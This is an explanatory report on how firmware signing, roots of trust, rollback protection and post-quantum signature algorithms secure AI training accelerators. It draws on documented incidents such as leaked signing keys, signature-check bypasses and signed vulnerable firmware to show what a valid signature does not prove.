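A valid signature establishes integrity and authenticity. Integrity means nobody has altered the file since a particular moment, such as when the maker finished it. Authenticity means the holder of a particular key approved the file. A hash can establish integrity, but only if it reached the buyer by a safer route than the file did. If both came from the same download page, an intruder who replaced the file could replace the hash too. The intruder couldn't replace a signature this way, because making one that fits the altered code requires the private key.

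Signing doesn't keep firmware secret. A maker can sign code that anyone can read, and encryption alone doesn't prove who wrote a file. A signature also doesn't make the code safe, since a maker can sign code that contains mistakes.

### From source code to a running chip

Suppose a maker is releasing version 1.4 of an accelerator's firmware, a file of 40 megabytes.

1. Engineers review the source code, and a build server compiles it into a single file, the image.
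2. The build server writes a manifest, a short file that lists the image's version, its hash and the chip model it is for.
3. Release staff send the manifest's hash to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the private key and never releases it. Two of them approve the request, and the HSM returns a signature.
4. The maker publishes a bundle of the image, the manifest, the signature and the public key. It can travel over any network, because the chip will check it on arrival.
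5. The operator loads the bundle into the accelerator's flash memory, often through the management controller.
6. At the next start-up, the accelerator runs code from its read-only memory (ROM), which the foundry fixed when it made the chip. This code hashes the public key in the bundle and compares the result with a hash that the maker burned into the chip's fuses.
7. If the two match, the ROM code uses the key to check the signature. It then checks the image's hash and version.
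8. The image starts, and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it.

The fuses hold a hash of the key because keys can be long. One modern type of key is 2,592 bytes and would need 20,736 fuses. An open chip design from CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, uses 384 fuses for the hash.

The HSM in step 3 protects the key from theft. Thales, which sells these devices, recommends models certified to level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3 for firmware keys. But the HSM receives only a hash of the image, so it would also sign a malicious one. If an intruder had altered the build server in step 1, every later step would work normally.

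### The condition the chip checks

Let F be the image, M the manifest, σ the signature, pk the public key and H the hash function. The chip's fuses hold a key hash h and a minimum version v. The chip runs F only if all four of these hold:

H(pk) = h

Verify(pk, M, σ) = true

H(F) = the hash listed in M

version listed in M ≥ v

The toy RSA key from earlier shows why the first line matters. The maker's public key was 33 and 3. Suppose a toy hash adds up a key's digits, so the fuses hold 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

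An attacker writes malicious firmware with a hash of 8. They can't sign it with the maker's private key, so they make their own key pair, with 55 and 3 as the public key and 27 as the private one. Raising 8 to the power of 27, dividing by 55 and keeping the remainder gives a signature of 2. The signature is valid under the attacker's public key, because 2 cubed is 8, which matches the hash. But the chip rejects that key because the digits of 55 and 3 add up to 13, not the required sum.

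A digit sum is a poor hash because a public key of 51 and 3 would also give 9. With a real hash such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a second key whose hash matches the value stored in the fuses.

#### GPUs that skip the check

A signature protects a device only if the device checks it. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an attack called MOLE on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers. The ordinary graphics driver supplies the firmware for a small control processor inside the GPU, which runs it without checking a signature. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore substitute their own firmware. MOLE copied protected data out at more than 40 megabytes a second, or a terabyte in about seven hours, and could also change the results of AI models.

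In Hasan's remedy, a more privileged layer of software on the main processor checks the firmware and then locks its memory. Without the lock, an attacker could wait for the check to succeed and then swap the code before it ran. Engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". The check took 1.34 milliseconds on average in software that imitated the hardware, so it might be slower or faster on a real GPU.

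### Roots of trust in practice

Each piece of firmware depends on the one that checked it, but nothing checks the first piece. The chip's ROM code, fuses and surrounding circuits form the root of trust. A root altered by an attacker can accept any firmware and still appear to work normally. The maker can't fix a mistake in ROM after the chip leaves the factory, so designers try to keep the root small.

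The best public example is CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification for a root of trust that chip designers can build into GPUs, CPUs, network cards and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project. Its circuit designs and firmware are open and meant to be used unchanged.

The specification follows a NIST guide that requires the root of trust to authenticate new firmware, detect corrupted firmware, and restore a good copy. Caliptra's core records what the chip has loaded and signs a report of it. A larger version, the Caliptra Subsystem, also handles updates and recovery. A chip designer can adopt the core alone and use a separate part for updates and recovery, so a buyer should ask which version an accelerator has.

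Google fits its own servers with a separate security chip called Titan. OpenTitan, a project that Google launched with partners in 2019, publishes an open design for a similar chip.

| Design | Location | Who can inspect the design |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Inside the processor or network chip | Anyone |
| OpenTitan's Earl Grey | A separate chip on the board | Anyone |
| Google's Titan | A separate chip on the board | Google |
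| NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs | Inside the GPU, with further security chips on the board | NVIDIA and whoever it admits |
| AMD's data-centre GPUs | A security processor inside the GPU | AMD and whoever it admits |

A separate security chip is easier to add to an existing server, but its wires are exposed. An attacker can fit a small circuit called an interposer between the flash memory and the processor. The interposer supplies genuine firmware when the security chip checks it and malicious firmware when the processor starts. According to CHIPS Alliance, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can do this. A root of trust inside the processor does not have these exposed wires.

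Caliptra isn't designed to withstand an attacker who opens the chip's package. Its specification also doesn't cover how a company integrates the design into its own chip or how the foundry makes that chip, so a buyer can't tell from the published design whether a delivered accelerator contains exactly that design.

NVIDIA says its data-centre GPUs have signed firmware, a root of trust on the chip, the ability to revoke old firmware and protection against some physical attacks. AMD's public driver documentation describes a security processor that validates and loads firmware for the GPU's other blocks. Neither company publishes the start-up code, so a buyer has to rely on the maker's claims, on outside reviews the maker commissions, and on researchers who take the chips apart.

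### Old versions and stolen keys

A signature doesn't expire by itself, so the signature on version 1.2 remains valid after the maker releases 1.4. If 1.2 has a serious flaw, an attacker who can write to the flash memory could load that version and exploit the flaw. The fourth condition is meant to prevent this attack, called rollback.

The chip usually compares a security version number, which is separate from the release number. Makers raise it only when they fix a flaw and want to permanently block the images that contain it. If releases 1.2 and 1.3 both have security version 6 and 1.4 has 7, an operator can go back from 1.3 to 1.2, but neither will run once the chip's minimum has risen to 7.

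CHIPS Alliance gives the counter for Caliptra's main firmware 128 fuses. Each blown fuse raises the minimum firmware version the chip accepts by one, and a blown fuse can't be restored, so the minimum can rise at most 128 times. Another fuse turns the check off. A buyer should ask how that fuse is set, since a chip's data sheet could list the feature even if the chip ships with it disabled.

Raising the minimum firmware version too early can leave accelerators stuck on a bad release. An operator with 10,000 accelerators might install a new release on 100 of them and watch for a week. If the release slows training and the minimum has already risen, those 100 can't go back to the old version. Waiting a week to raise the minimum avoids this, but an attacker can still load the old, flawed version in the meantime. Most operators would probably accept that week of exposure unless attackers were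 already using the flaw.

Hasan's design has a small error. It requires a new image's version to be greater than that of the last accepted image. Taken literally, this would make a machine reject the same firmware the next time it started. The check must also accept an equal version.

A maker that loses control of its signing key must revoke it, which blocks every image signed with that key, whatever its version. The maker has to prepare for this before it ships the chip. One method is to create four key pairs, burn a hash of all four public keys into the fuses, and add a revocation fuse for each key. If someone steals the first private key, the maker signs an update with the second, and installing the update blows the first key's fuse. Devices that never receive the update continue to accept images signed with the stolen key. After three thefts the maker has one key left, which it can't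 revoke without leaving the chip with no valid key.

### A second signature from the owner

Signing firmware lets the manufacturer decide which firmware can run on a device. Some large buyers want a veto over that decision, and Caliptra provides one by requiring the device's owner to sign the firmware as well. The chip then checks both signatures.

For a training company, the main benefit of dual signing is control over when its chips accept an update. If intruders got malicious code into a maker's official updates, as happened at SolarWinds, a chip that checked only the maker's signature could accept it within hours of release. With dual signing, the chip would reject the update until the company's engineers had tested and signed it. This helps only if someone discovers the problem before then, through the tests or otherwise, so a company that signs every update on the day it arrives gains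 little.

The owner also needs its own HSM, approval procedure and backup key, because if it loses the only copy of its private key, it may be unable to update the fleet.

The hash of the maker's key is stored in permanent fuses, but CHIPS Alliance lists the owner's hash as a register, which is temporary storage that other parts of the chip or server have to fill at each start-up. This makes a used chip easier to sell, because the next owner can supply a different hash. However, an attacker who controls whatever fills the register could also supply their own hash. They would still need firmware signed by the maker, so they could at most load a genuine version that the owner doesn't want.

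### Signature algorithms

Nearly all firmware signatures today rely on RSA or on elliptic curves, which are newer and need much shorter keys. Both are vulnerable in the long term because a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary chips and avoid the mathematical problems that quantum computers are known to solve quickly.

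| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Depends on | Open to known quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3072-bit | 384 | 384 | Factoring large numbers | Yes |
| Elliptic curve (ECDSA), P-256 | 64 | 64 | Elliptic-curve logarithms | Yes |
| Elliptic curve (ECDSA), P-384 | 96 | 96 | Elliptic-curve logarithms | Yes |
| LMS, 15-level tree, 192-bit hash | 48 | 1,620 | Hashes | No |
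| XMSS, 10-level tree, 256-bit hash | 68 | 2,500 | Hashes | No |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Lattices | No practical one |
| SLH-DSA, shortest signatures | 32 | 7,856 | Hashes | No |

The longer signatures matter little for firmware. Even an ML-DSA signature would add only about 0.01% to a 40-megabyte image, and the chip checks it only at start-up. Longer signatures are a bigger problem for websites, where a browser may need several for each connection.

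#### How hashes can make a signature

LMS and XMSS need only a good hash function. To sign a digit between 0 and 15, the maker first picks a random secret and hashes it 15 times, feeding each result into the next hash. The maker publishes the final value. To sign the digit 6, the maker reveals the result of the sixth hash. Anyone can hash that value nine more times and check that the result matches the published value.

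A forger can't turn the 6 into a 5, because that would mean running the hash backwards, but can turn it into a 7 by hashing the revealed value once more. To prevent this, the maker also signs a checksum that gets smaller whenever a digit gets bigger. A forger who raised a digit would then have to run the hash backwards somewhere in the checksum. A 192-bit hash contains 48 such digits, and the checksum adds three more, for a total of 51.

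Each set of 51 secrets is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal other points on the same chains. LMS therefore uses many sets, combined in a tree of hashes with one short public key at the top. A 15-level tree holds 32,768 (2^15) sets.

The maker must then never use a set twice. If its staff restored an HSM from last week's backup, the device might sign again with sets it used in the past week, and someone with both signatures from the same set might be able to forge a third. Thales notes that Caliptra recommends creating LMS trees at separate sites, so a backup site can sign with its own tree instead of a copy.

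Running out of signatures is less of a worry. At 20 releases a week, 32,768 signatures last more than 31 years. At 100 test builds a day, they would last about 328 days, so a maker should sign test builds with separate keys. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* separates test, development and production keys, and a chip in its production state accepts only production keys.

ML-DSA has no such limit and fits more easily into an ordinary signing service. It relies on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have studied these problems for less time than they have studied hashes. SLH-DSA relies on hashes and doesn't require the maker to keep count either, but it has the longest signatures in the table.

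#### Two algorithms at once

A hybrid device requires two signatures made with different algorithms. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, the Earl Grey chip uses elliptic-curve signatures on P-256 together with SLH-DSA. In an early version of Caliptra, a fuse set whether the device used elliptic-curve signatures alone or together with LMS. Since version 2.0, released in July 2025, Caliptra can pair elliptic-curve signatures with either LMS or ML-DSA-87.

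The chip has to require both a valid elliptic-curve signature and a valid ML-DSA signature. If it accepts either one, a forger needs to break only the weaker algorithm, and the stronger one adds no protection. A data sheet that lists "support" for ML-DSA could describe a chip that requires both signatures or one that accepts either, so the buyer should ask whether the chip will run firmware that has a valid elliptic-curve signature but no ML-DSA signature.

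### Deadlines for firmware

A website's operator can replace a signature algorithm by installing new software and a new certificate, but the code that makes an accelerator's first signature check is in ROM and can't be updated. Although the maker could add a post-quantum check to the second stage of firmware, an attacker who could forge the old kind of signature would be able to replace that whole stage, including the new check.

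The NSA warned in its advisory of 2 December 2026 that algorithms in firmware signatures and roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" (quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). Buyers who don't consider this when ordering equipment may have to replace it later.

Quantum computers are in one way a less urgent threat to signatures than to encryption. A spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it in ten years, but a forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts the key. Buyers therefore need a signature algorithm that will hold until the hardware retires, which is 2033 for an accelerator that enters service in 2027 and runs for six years. Results from Google and the start-up Oratomic suggest that quantum computers could threaten RSA and elliptic curves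 sooner than many scientists had predicted, as reported in Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which the NSA (2022) announced in September, sets the strictest timetable. It covers national security systems, such as those that hold classified data or serve military command, and permits LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA-87 for firmware signing.

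| Date | What CNSA 2.0 expects |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Vendors start moving firmware signatures to the new algorithms |
| 2025 | The new algorithms become the preferred choice for firmware |
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 2030 | Firmware signing uses only the new algorithms |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) pointed out that the NSA issued its December advisory 30 days before the January deadline. CNSA 2.0 leaves out SLH-DSA, so an Earl Grey chip wouldn't qualify with its current pair of algorithms, even though SLH-DSA relies on the same kind of mathematics as LMS. The omission seems to reflect the NSA's preference for a short list more than doubt about the algorithm's strength.

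Civilian agencies have more time. A June memo from the White House budget office requires them to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 and the rest by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Private AI developers buying for themselves have no such deadline, but they will still benefit if chip makers build one product for all their customers.

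### AI-assisted attacks on signatures

Until recently, almost the only reason to replace RSA and elliptic curves was that quantum computers could break them. In autumn 2026, AI systems began finding weaknesses that ordinary computers could exploit, though none so far breaks the signatures on current firmware.

In a result from November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures and factor keys in bulk for 1024-bit RSA, an old and short key length (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The Russian technology site iXBT reported a 1,600-fold gain over the best earlier attack for forgery, and a 30-fold gain for each extra key in bulk factoring. The forgery works only when the attacker controls about half or more of the block being signed. Keys of 2048 bits and longer are not at risk from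 this work.

NIST stopped approving 1024-bit RSA for new signatures after 2013, so the accelerators in a new cluster are very unlikely to depend on it. Smaller parts, such as pump controllers and power units, are more likely to use it because their designs may predate the change and their makers may never have had a reason to replace the key. One signing key usually serves every unit of a model, so breaking a key, though expensive, can let an attacker forge firmware for thousands of devices. The buyer can ask each maker for the algorithm and key length, and treat firmware signed with 1024-bit RSA as unsigned.

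Longer RSA keys are slightly less secure than previously estimated. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique from September that is practical against 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an Anthropic engineer used the company's AI model, Claude, that month to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. Rumours in late November that a laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA proved untrue.

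On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the algorithm is slower at real key sizes than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. The panel still recommended hybrids, easily replaceable algorithms and the highest security level each application can support. This is a modest argument for signing firmware with LMS or XMSS rather than ML-DSA, or with a hybrid that includes one of them.

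Algorithms in ROM are hard to make "easily replaceable." A designer can include several and use a fuse to select between them, as Caliptra does, but each one adds code that nobody can patch, so two well-tested algorithms are probably a better choice than five.

The joint statement of 5 December is more worrying but less specific. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

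Since the companies urge everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, the weaknesses are presumably in RSA, elliptic curves or both. One hint points to elliptic curves. Two days earlier, Google and Mozilla had announced that they would move away from the curve P-256, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi's newsletter account of the week. Earl Grey pairs P-256 with SLH-DSA, which would still stop a forged image if P-256 were broken. A chip that checked only P-256 would have no such protection.

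The statement does not suggest that anyone can forge a firmware signature today, and it gives no reason to remove working accelerators from a cluster. It does make it harder to justify buying new accelerators whose ROM checks only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. They can meet that schedule for software but not for the ROM of chips they already have. For those chips, an operator can restrict who can write to the flash memory, because a forger still has to get the false firmware onto the device.

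## What a valid signature does not prove

Firmware can be dangerous even when nobody has broken the cryptography behind its signature. An operator who installs an update usually reasons that it is validly signed and therefore safe to run. That conclusion holds only under these conditions:

1. Nobody except the maker can use the signing key.
2. The device checks the signature correctly, and the signature covers everything that the device then runs.
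3. The version is current, so it has no flaws that a later release fixes.
4. The signer's code is benign and sound.

All four premises have failed on real products.

### Keys that other people had

A server's main processor starts up using firmware called UEFI. Its Secure Boot feature checks signatures on the code that loads the operating system. Whoever holds the private half of Secure Boot's master key, the Platform Key, can change the list of signers that Secure Boot accepts.

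American Megatrends International (AMI), which sells start-up firmware to computer makers, generated some Platform Keys for testing and probably supplied them as examples. Each maker should have replaced them with its own. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly announced that hundreds of device models still used the test keys, a failure it named PKfail. Some of the keys' certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". Someone had put the private half of one key in a public code repository in December 2022, protected by a four-character password. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine that used that key could use the private half to make Secure Boot accept their own code. TechRadar reported that PKfail affected almost 900 devices and involved 22 different keys, in firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024.

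PKfail is fairly easy to repair because the Platform Key is in rewritable memory. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, directed owners to new firmware and to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. A buyer can read the Platform Key on every delivered server. If servers from two unrelated brands have the same key, at least one brand did not make its own.

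A key whose hash is in a chip's fuses is much harder to replace. Intel's Boot Guard, which checks start-up firmware, relies on a key hash in the chipset's fuses. In March 2023 intruders attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and circuit boards, and its private keys later became public. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted keys for signing firmware images for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* had earlier put the Boot Guard figure at 116.

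Binarly (2025) explained in a conference talk that nobody can change that hash, so devices remain vulnerable years after a leak. An affected machine will accept forged start-up firmware for as long as it is in service, but the forger still has to write the firmware to the machine's flash memory. Binarly also searched the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that the intruders had planted anything there.

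Buying from several brands may not protect against a leaked key. After a September 2022 leak involving a manufacturer of Lenovo computers, Binarly found the same Boot Guard key on devices from Intel and Supermicro.

Thieves have also stolen signing keys from NVIDIA. In early 2022 a group called LAPSUS$ published company files that included two code-signing certificates and their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows normally rejects expired certificates but has looser rules for those issued before 29 July 2015. Within hours of one researcher's warning about the certificates, another posted links to malware signed with them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used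 by Malware*.

The stolen certificates were for Windows software, and there is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the keys for GPU firmware. But expiry dates would be even less useful on a GPU, because a chip that has just started usually has no trustworthy clock.

#### Protecting keys and exposing forgeries

Keeping private keys in a hardware security module would not have helped with PKfail, because makers shipped keys that another company had generated. Revoking a stolen key does not protect machines that never receive the update, unless they also require a signature from the owner, which the thief cannot produce with only the maker's key.

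Another defence is a public log of signed releases. The maker adds the hash of every release to the log, and the operator refuses firmware whose hash isn't there. Someone who steals the signing key then has to log a forged release to get operators to accept it, and the maker may notice a release it never made.

The log combines the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. With eight releases, an operator needs only three other hashes to confirm that a particular release is in the log. With N releases, the operator needs about log₂ N. For a million releases that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

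Web browsers rely on logs like this for website certificates, and Google publishes one for the system software of its Pixel phones. Accelerators generally check only signatures when they start, so a cluster operator would have to check the log before installing an update. Someone who wrote forged firmware straight to a flash chip would bypass that check. A dishonest log operator could also show different lists to different customers, so independent parties need to compare and sign the top hash. The log exposes a forged release only if someone at the maker reads the log.

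### Checks that missed some of the code

Supermicro's management controllers used strong cryptography, generally 4096-bit RSA keys and SHA-512 hashes, according to Ivanov's *Broken Trust* (2025). But the controllers used a list inside the uploaded file to determine which bytes to hash, so a specially made file could pass the check and still contain code that Supermicro had never signed.

A valid signature shows that the maker approved the bytes that were hashed. It shows that the maker approved the bytes the device runs only if all of them were hashed, each in the place where the maker put it. On the Supermicro boards, an attacker could make the device run different bytes from the ones that were hashed.

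NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro patched it in January 2025. Ivanov's team at Binarly then bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in boards that used another version of the check. Both discoveries became public in September 2025, with severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). The team also bypassed the patches for those two flaws. Supermicro released working fixes in January 2026, after more than a year and three rounds of updates (Ivanov, *Have you patched?*, 2026).

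The scores are moderate because an attacker first needs administrator access to the controller, but they probably understate the danger in a training cluster. An intruder who has replaced the controller's firmware may keep access for as long as the board is in use, even if the owner changes the stolen password.

According to Supermicro's documentation, one of the boards, the X13SEM-F, had a root of trust for its controller firmware. But Ivanov found that at start-up the controller checked only the bootloader, the first program to run, and not the operating system kernel that ran after it. The final fixes also have weaknesses because Supermicro kept the same signing keys and, on the X13SEM-F, put the new checks in a less protected part of the controller's software, where an attacker with full control of the controller might disable them.

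Secure Boot can have the same kind of gap. Many makers include the UEFI Shell, a program for diagnosing faults, in their firmware and hide it when Secure Boot is on, because it can change the machine's memory. The CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (September 2026) warned that an attacker who can edit a server's start-up options may be able to run the shell even when Secure Boot is on. The attacker doesn't need to forge anything, because the shell is part of the maker's approved firmware. AMI, Cisco, Gigabyte and Insyde confirmed that they were affected. Sixteen of the 22 vendors listed were still marked "unknown", although the centre had notified most of them five months earlier.

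A buyer would have struggled to find Supermicro's flaw with an ordinary acceptance test. If a technician had changed one signed byte in a genuine update, the controller would have rejected the file, and the board would have passed the test. Finding the flaw took specialists trying to defeat the check, and they had to try again after each patch. A buyer should therefore ask who tested the supplier's last fix, which bytes the signature covers, and whether the device checks them again at every start.

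### Old versions and late fixes

In 2021 researchers discovered ILObleed, malicious firmware in the management controllers of HPE servers. It wiped disks, and reinstalling the operating system did not remove it. The attackers used a flaw that HPE had fixed four years earlier in an update the owners had not installed, according to the Polish news report *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* (Spider's Web, 2026).

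An attacker may also be able to reinstall an old version. On the X13SEM-F, Ivanov could replace version 01.04.15 of the controller's firmware with the older 01.02.33, which had a valid signature. The January 2026 update blocks this, apparently as a side effect of a new check that rejects the layout of older files. Rollback counters are a more dependable protection.

Installing the latest firmware removes only flaws that the maker has fixed. Spider's Web reported that the security researcher HD Moore searched the internet for exposed management controllers in summer 2026 and found more than 86,000, of which about 75,000 had a password weakness first described in 2013. *Out of band, out of mind*, Kerner's report on another talk Moore gave the same month, gave lower figures. About 51,000 devices responded to IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely, and 23,000 to 25,000 of them would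 send a scrambled password to anyone who requested it. The two counts may have covered different devices. The weakness is in the design of IPMI, so new firmware usually can't remove it. The owner has to switch IPMI off or limit who can reach the controller.

A serious flaw can also become public before most buyers can get a fix. In October 2026 the developers of EDK II, the open-source code on which most server makers base their UEFI firmware, disclosed a 16-year-old memory error with a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. Someone on the local network could exploit it while a server was booting over the network, and possibly run their own code before the operating system loaded. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* credits the discovery to Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google.

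The researchers had planned to keep the flaw private until January 2027 to give manufacturers time to prepare. But according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*, AMI publicly posted a proposed fix in September, which revealed the location of the error. The EDK II project adopted the fix on 15 October and published a warning a week later. Firmware companies then had to add the fix to their own code, and server makers had to test it and release updates, which could take months.

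Until a server maker releases an update that fixes a flaw, an operator can be running the latest signed firmware and still have that flaw, even if its details are public. RAND's seven-day deadline for critical updates does not help until the update is released.

Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, notes that the flaw can be exploited only with certain network-boot set-ups, and that an attacker has to adapt the attack to each hardware model. But data centres often use network boot to install software on many machines at once, so a training cluster is more exposed than an office. Until the update arrives, the operator can turn off network boot or isolate the network that servers use to start up.

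### Signed mistakes and signed malice

AMI also writes MegaRAC, software that many brands use on their management controllers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, that lets an attacker log in remotely as an administrator without a password. The attacker can then change firmware, restart servers endlessly or damage them with excess voltage, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The vulnerable firmware was genuine, so a signature check would have accepted it.

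The Hacker News listed products from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack among those affected. The HPE model, the Cray XD670, is an AI training server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. AMI released its fix on 11 March, and HPE and Lenovo then had to add it to their own firmware. In 2023 TechRadar's *This large-scale hack could affect millions of servers across the world*, about an earlier pair of flaws in AMI's code, listed AMD, Dell, Gigabyte, Huawei and NVIDIA among the other companies that used it. A buyer who splits an order between two server brands may therefore get the same AMI flaw in both.

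On 25 June 2025 CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a management-controller flaw, to its list of flaws that attackers have used. It was the first of its kind on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a deadline of 16 July for federal agencies to fix it. CISA gave no details of the attacks, so outsiders can't tell how many servers were involved or whether any of them trained AI models.

Other controller software has similar problems. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Moore described 123 flaws in management controllers from eight vendors, most still unpatched. One, in the open-source project OpenBMC, let an attacker log in as any user. Kerner lists Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField cards, Intel and Google among the users of OpenBMC. The GB300 rack uses BlueField cards, so its owner has good reason to ask NVIDIA which firmware release fixes the flaw.

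Accelerators have such flaws too. On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 98 in its GPU driver package, including some in firmware, and rated 63 of them high, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). An earlier flaw in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre systems, which scored only 4.2 out of 10 for severity, came from a wrong setting in the GPU's start-up firmware. According to the public record *CVE-2025-23301*, it could let an attacker choose an unsafe level of debug access and perhaps stop the GPU working. A signature check could not have caught it, because NVIDIA had signed the wrong setting along with the rest of the firmware.

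Sometimes the signed code is malicious. In 2018 intruders put a backdoor into the update tool of the Taiwanese computer maker Asus, and the infected tool reached customers with a genuine Asus signature. Kaspersky, the Russian security company that exposed the attack in 2019, estimated that more than a million computers might have received it. The backdoor looked for about 600 specific machines and did almost nothing on the rest, so most owners who tested the update would have seen nothing wrong.

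#### Reviewing the code and rebuilding it

Independent reviewers can examine the code itself. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, launched a review programme called S.A.F.E. with support from Google and Microsoft. A device maker pays an approved security firm to examine its source code. The firm then publishes a short report with the hash of the firmware version it examined, so a buyer can check whether a release matches the reviewed version.

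That hash applies to one release only. A rack with 15 kinds of firmware, each released four times a year, needs 60 reviews a year. Reviewers can concentrate on what has changed, but they will still miss things. After researchers found PixieFail, an earlier group of network-boot flaws in EDK II, several projects tested that code with huge numbers of malformed inputs. None of them appears to have caught the 16-year-old error, according to TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*. The maker also chooses and pays the reviewer, so a buyer should check what the review covered before relying on it.

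A review of source code is useful only if the firmware came from that source. This can be checked if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a compiler recording the time or processing files in a different order. Once engineers have removed those differences, the maker and another organisation can compile the source separately and compare hashes, excluding the signature, which only the maker can produce. If an intruder has added code on the maker's build server, the hashes won't match.

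Both organisations could still get the same bad result if they used the same tampered compiler, so they should obtain their tools separately. They also need the source code, which NVIDIA doesn't publish for its GPU firmware, and only a very large customer is likely to persuade it to let outsiders compile it. The check is much more practical for open projects such as OpenBMC, but the rebuilt firmware would still contain the login flaw that Moore found.

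Review, reproducible builds and public logs work best together. Reviewers examine the source code, a second build confirms that the firmware came from that source, and the log shows that every customer was offered the same release. The log would not have exposed the Asus backdoor, since everyone received the same file, but a second build from clean source probably would have.

An owner's second signature adds little here, because the owner's engineers would probably have approved AMI's flawed firmware too.

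### Suppliers that origin rules allow

A buyer could have followed every rule against Chinese suppliers and still bought equipment affected by most of the failures described here, because AMI, Supermicro, Intel and NVIDIA are American, and MSI and Asus are Taiwanese. Bloomberg's disputed 2018 story alleged that there were secret Chinese chips on Supermicro's boards, but the flaws that researchers have demonstrated are in Supermicro's own code.

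These failures are not enough to refute origin rules, because most of them were mistakes or thefts, and the rules are meant to prevent a state from ordering a supplier to do harm. If a government ordered a company to hide a backdoor in its firmware, the company would sign the firmware with its real key. The failures also don't show that excluded suppliers write better code. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* lists Huawei alongside HPE, Dell and Supermicro among the makers whose controllers had new flaws in Moore's research.

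Suppose, with invented figures, that any supplier has a 5% chance of a serious accidental failure over the life of a cluster, and that a supplier under a hostile government has an independent 3% chance of deliberate sabotage. Choosing a supplier from a friendly country reduces the total risk from about 7.9% to 5%. That reduction is worthwhile if it costs little, but most of the risk remains.

The failures weaken the case for origin rules more if attackers switch methods. A state that can log in through an unpatched flaw in an American controller has little need to compel a Chinese factory, so excluding the factory may hardly slow the state down. However, the owner can patch a flaw once someone finds it, while a supplier acting on a government's orders can put a new backdoor in the next release. An origin rule therefore helps operators more if they patch quickly and keep their controllers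 off the open network.

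## How a buyer learns which firmware an accelerator is running

The accelerator checks the firmware's signature internally, and the owner sees only whether the device starts. If the maker has signed five versions that the device still accepts, any of the five could be running. An inventory taken on delivery day soon goes out of date in a cluster where parts fail every day and spares arrive with whatever firmware the factory loaded.

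Attestation gives someone outside an accelerator evidence of which firmware it has loaded. The accelerator's root of trust takes measurements, which are hashes of the loaded firmware and settings, and sends a signed report of them to another computer. That computer checks the report, and the operator's software then decides what work the accelerator gets. Firmware signing stops unapproved code from running but does not provide this evidence.

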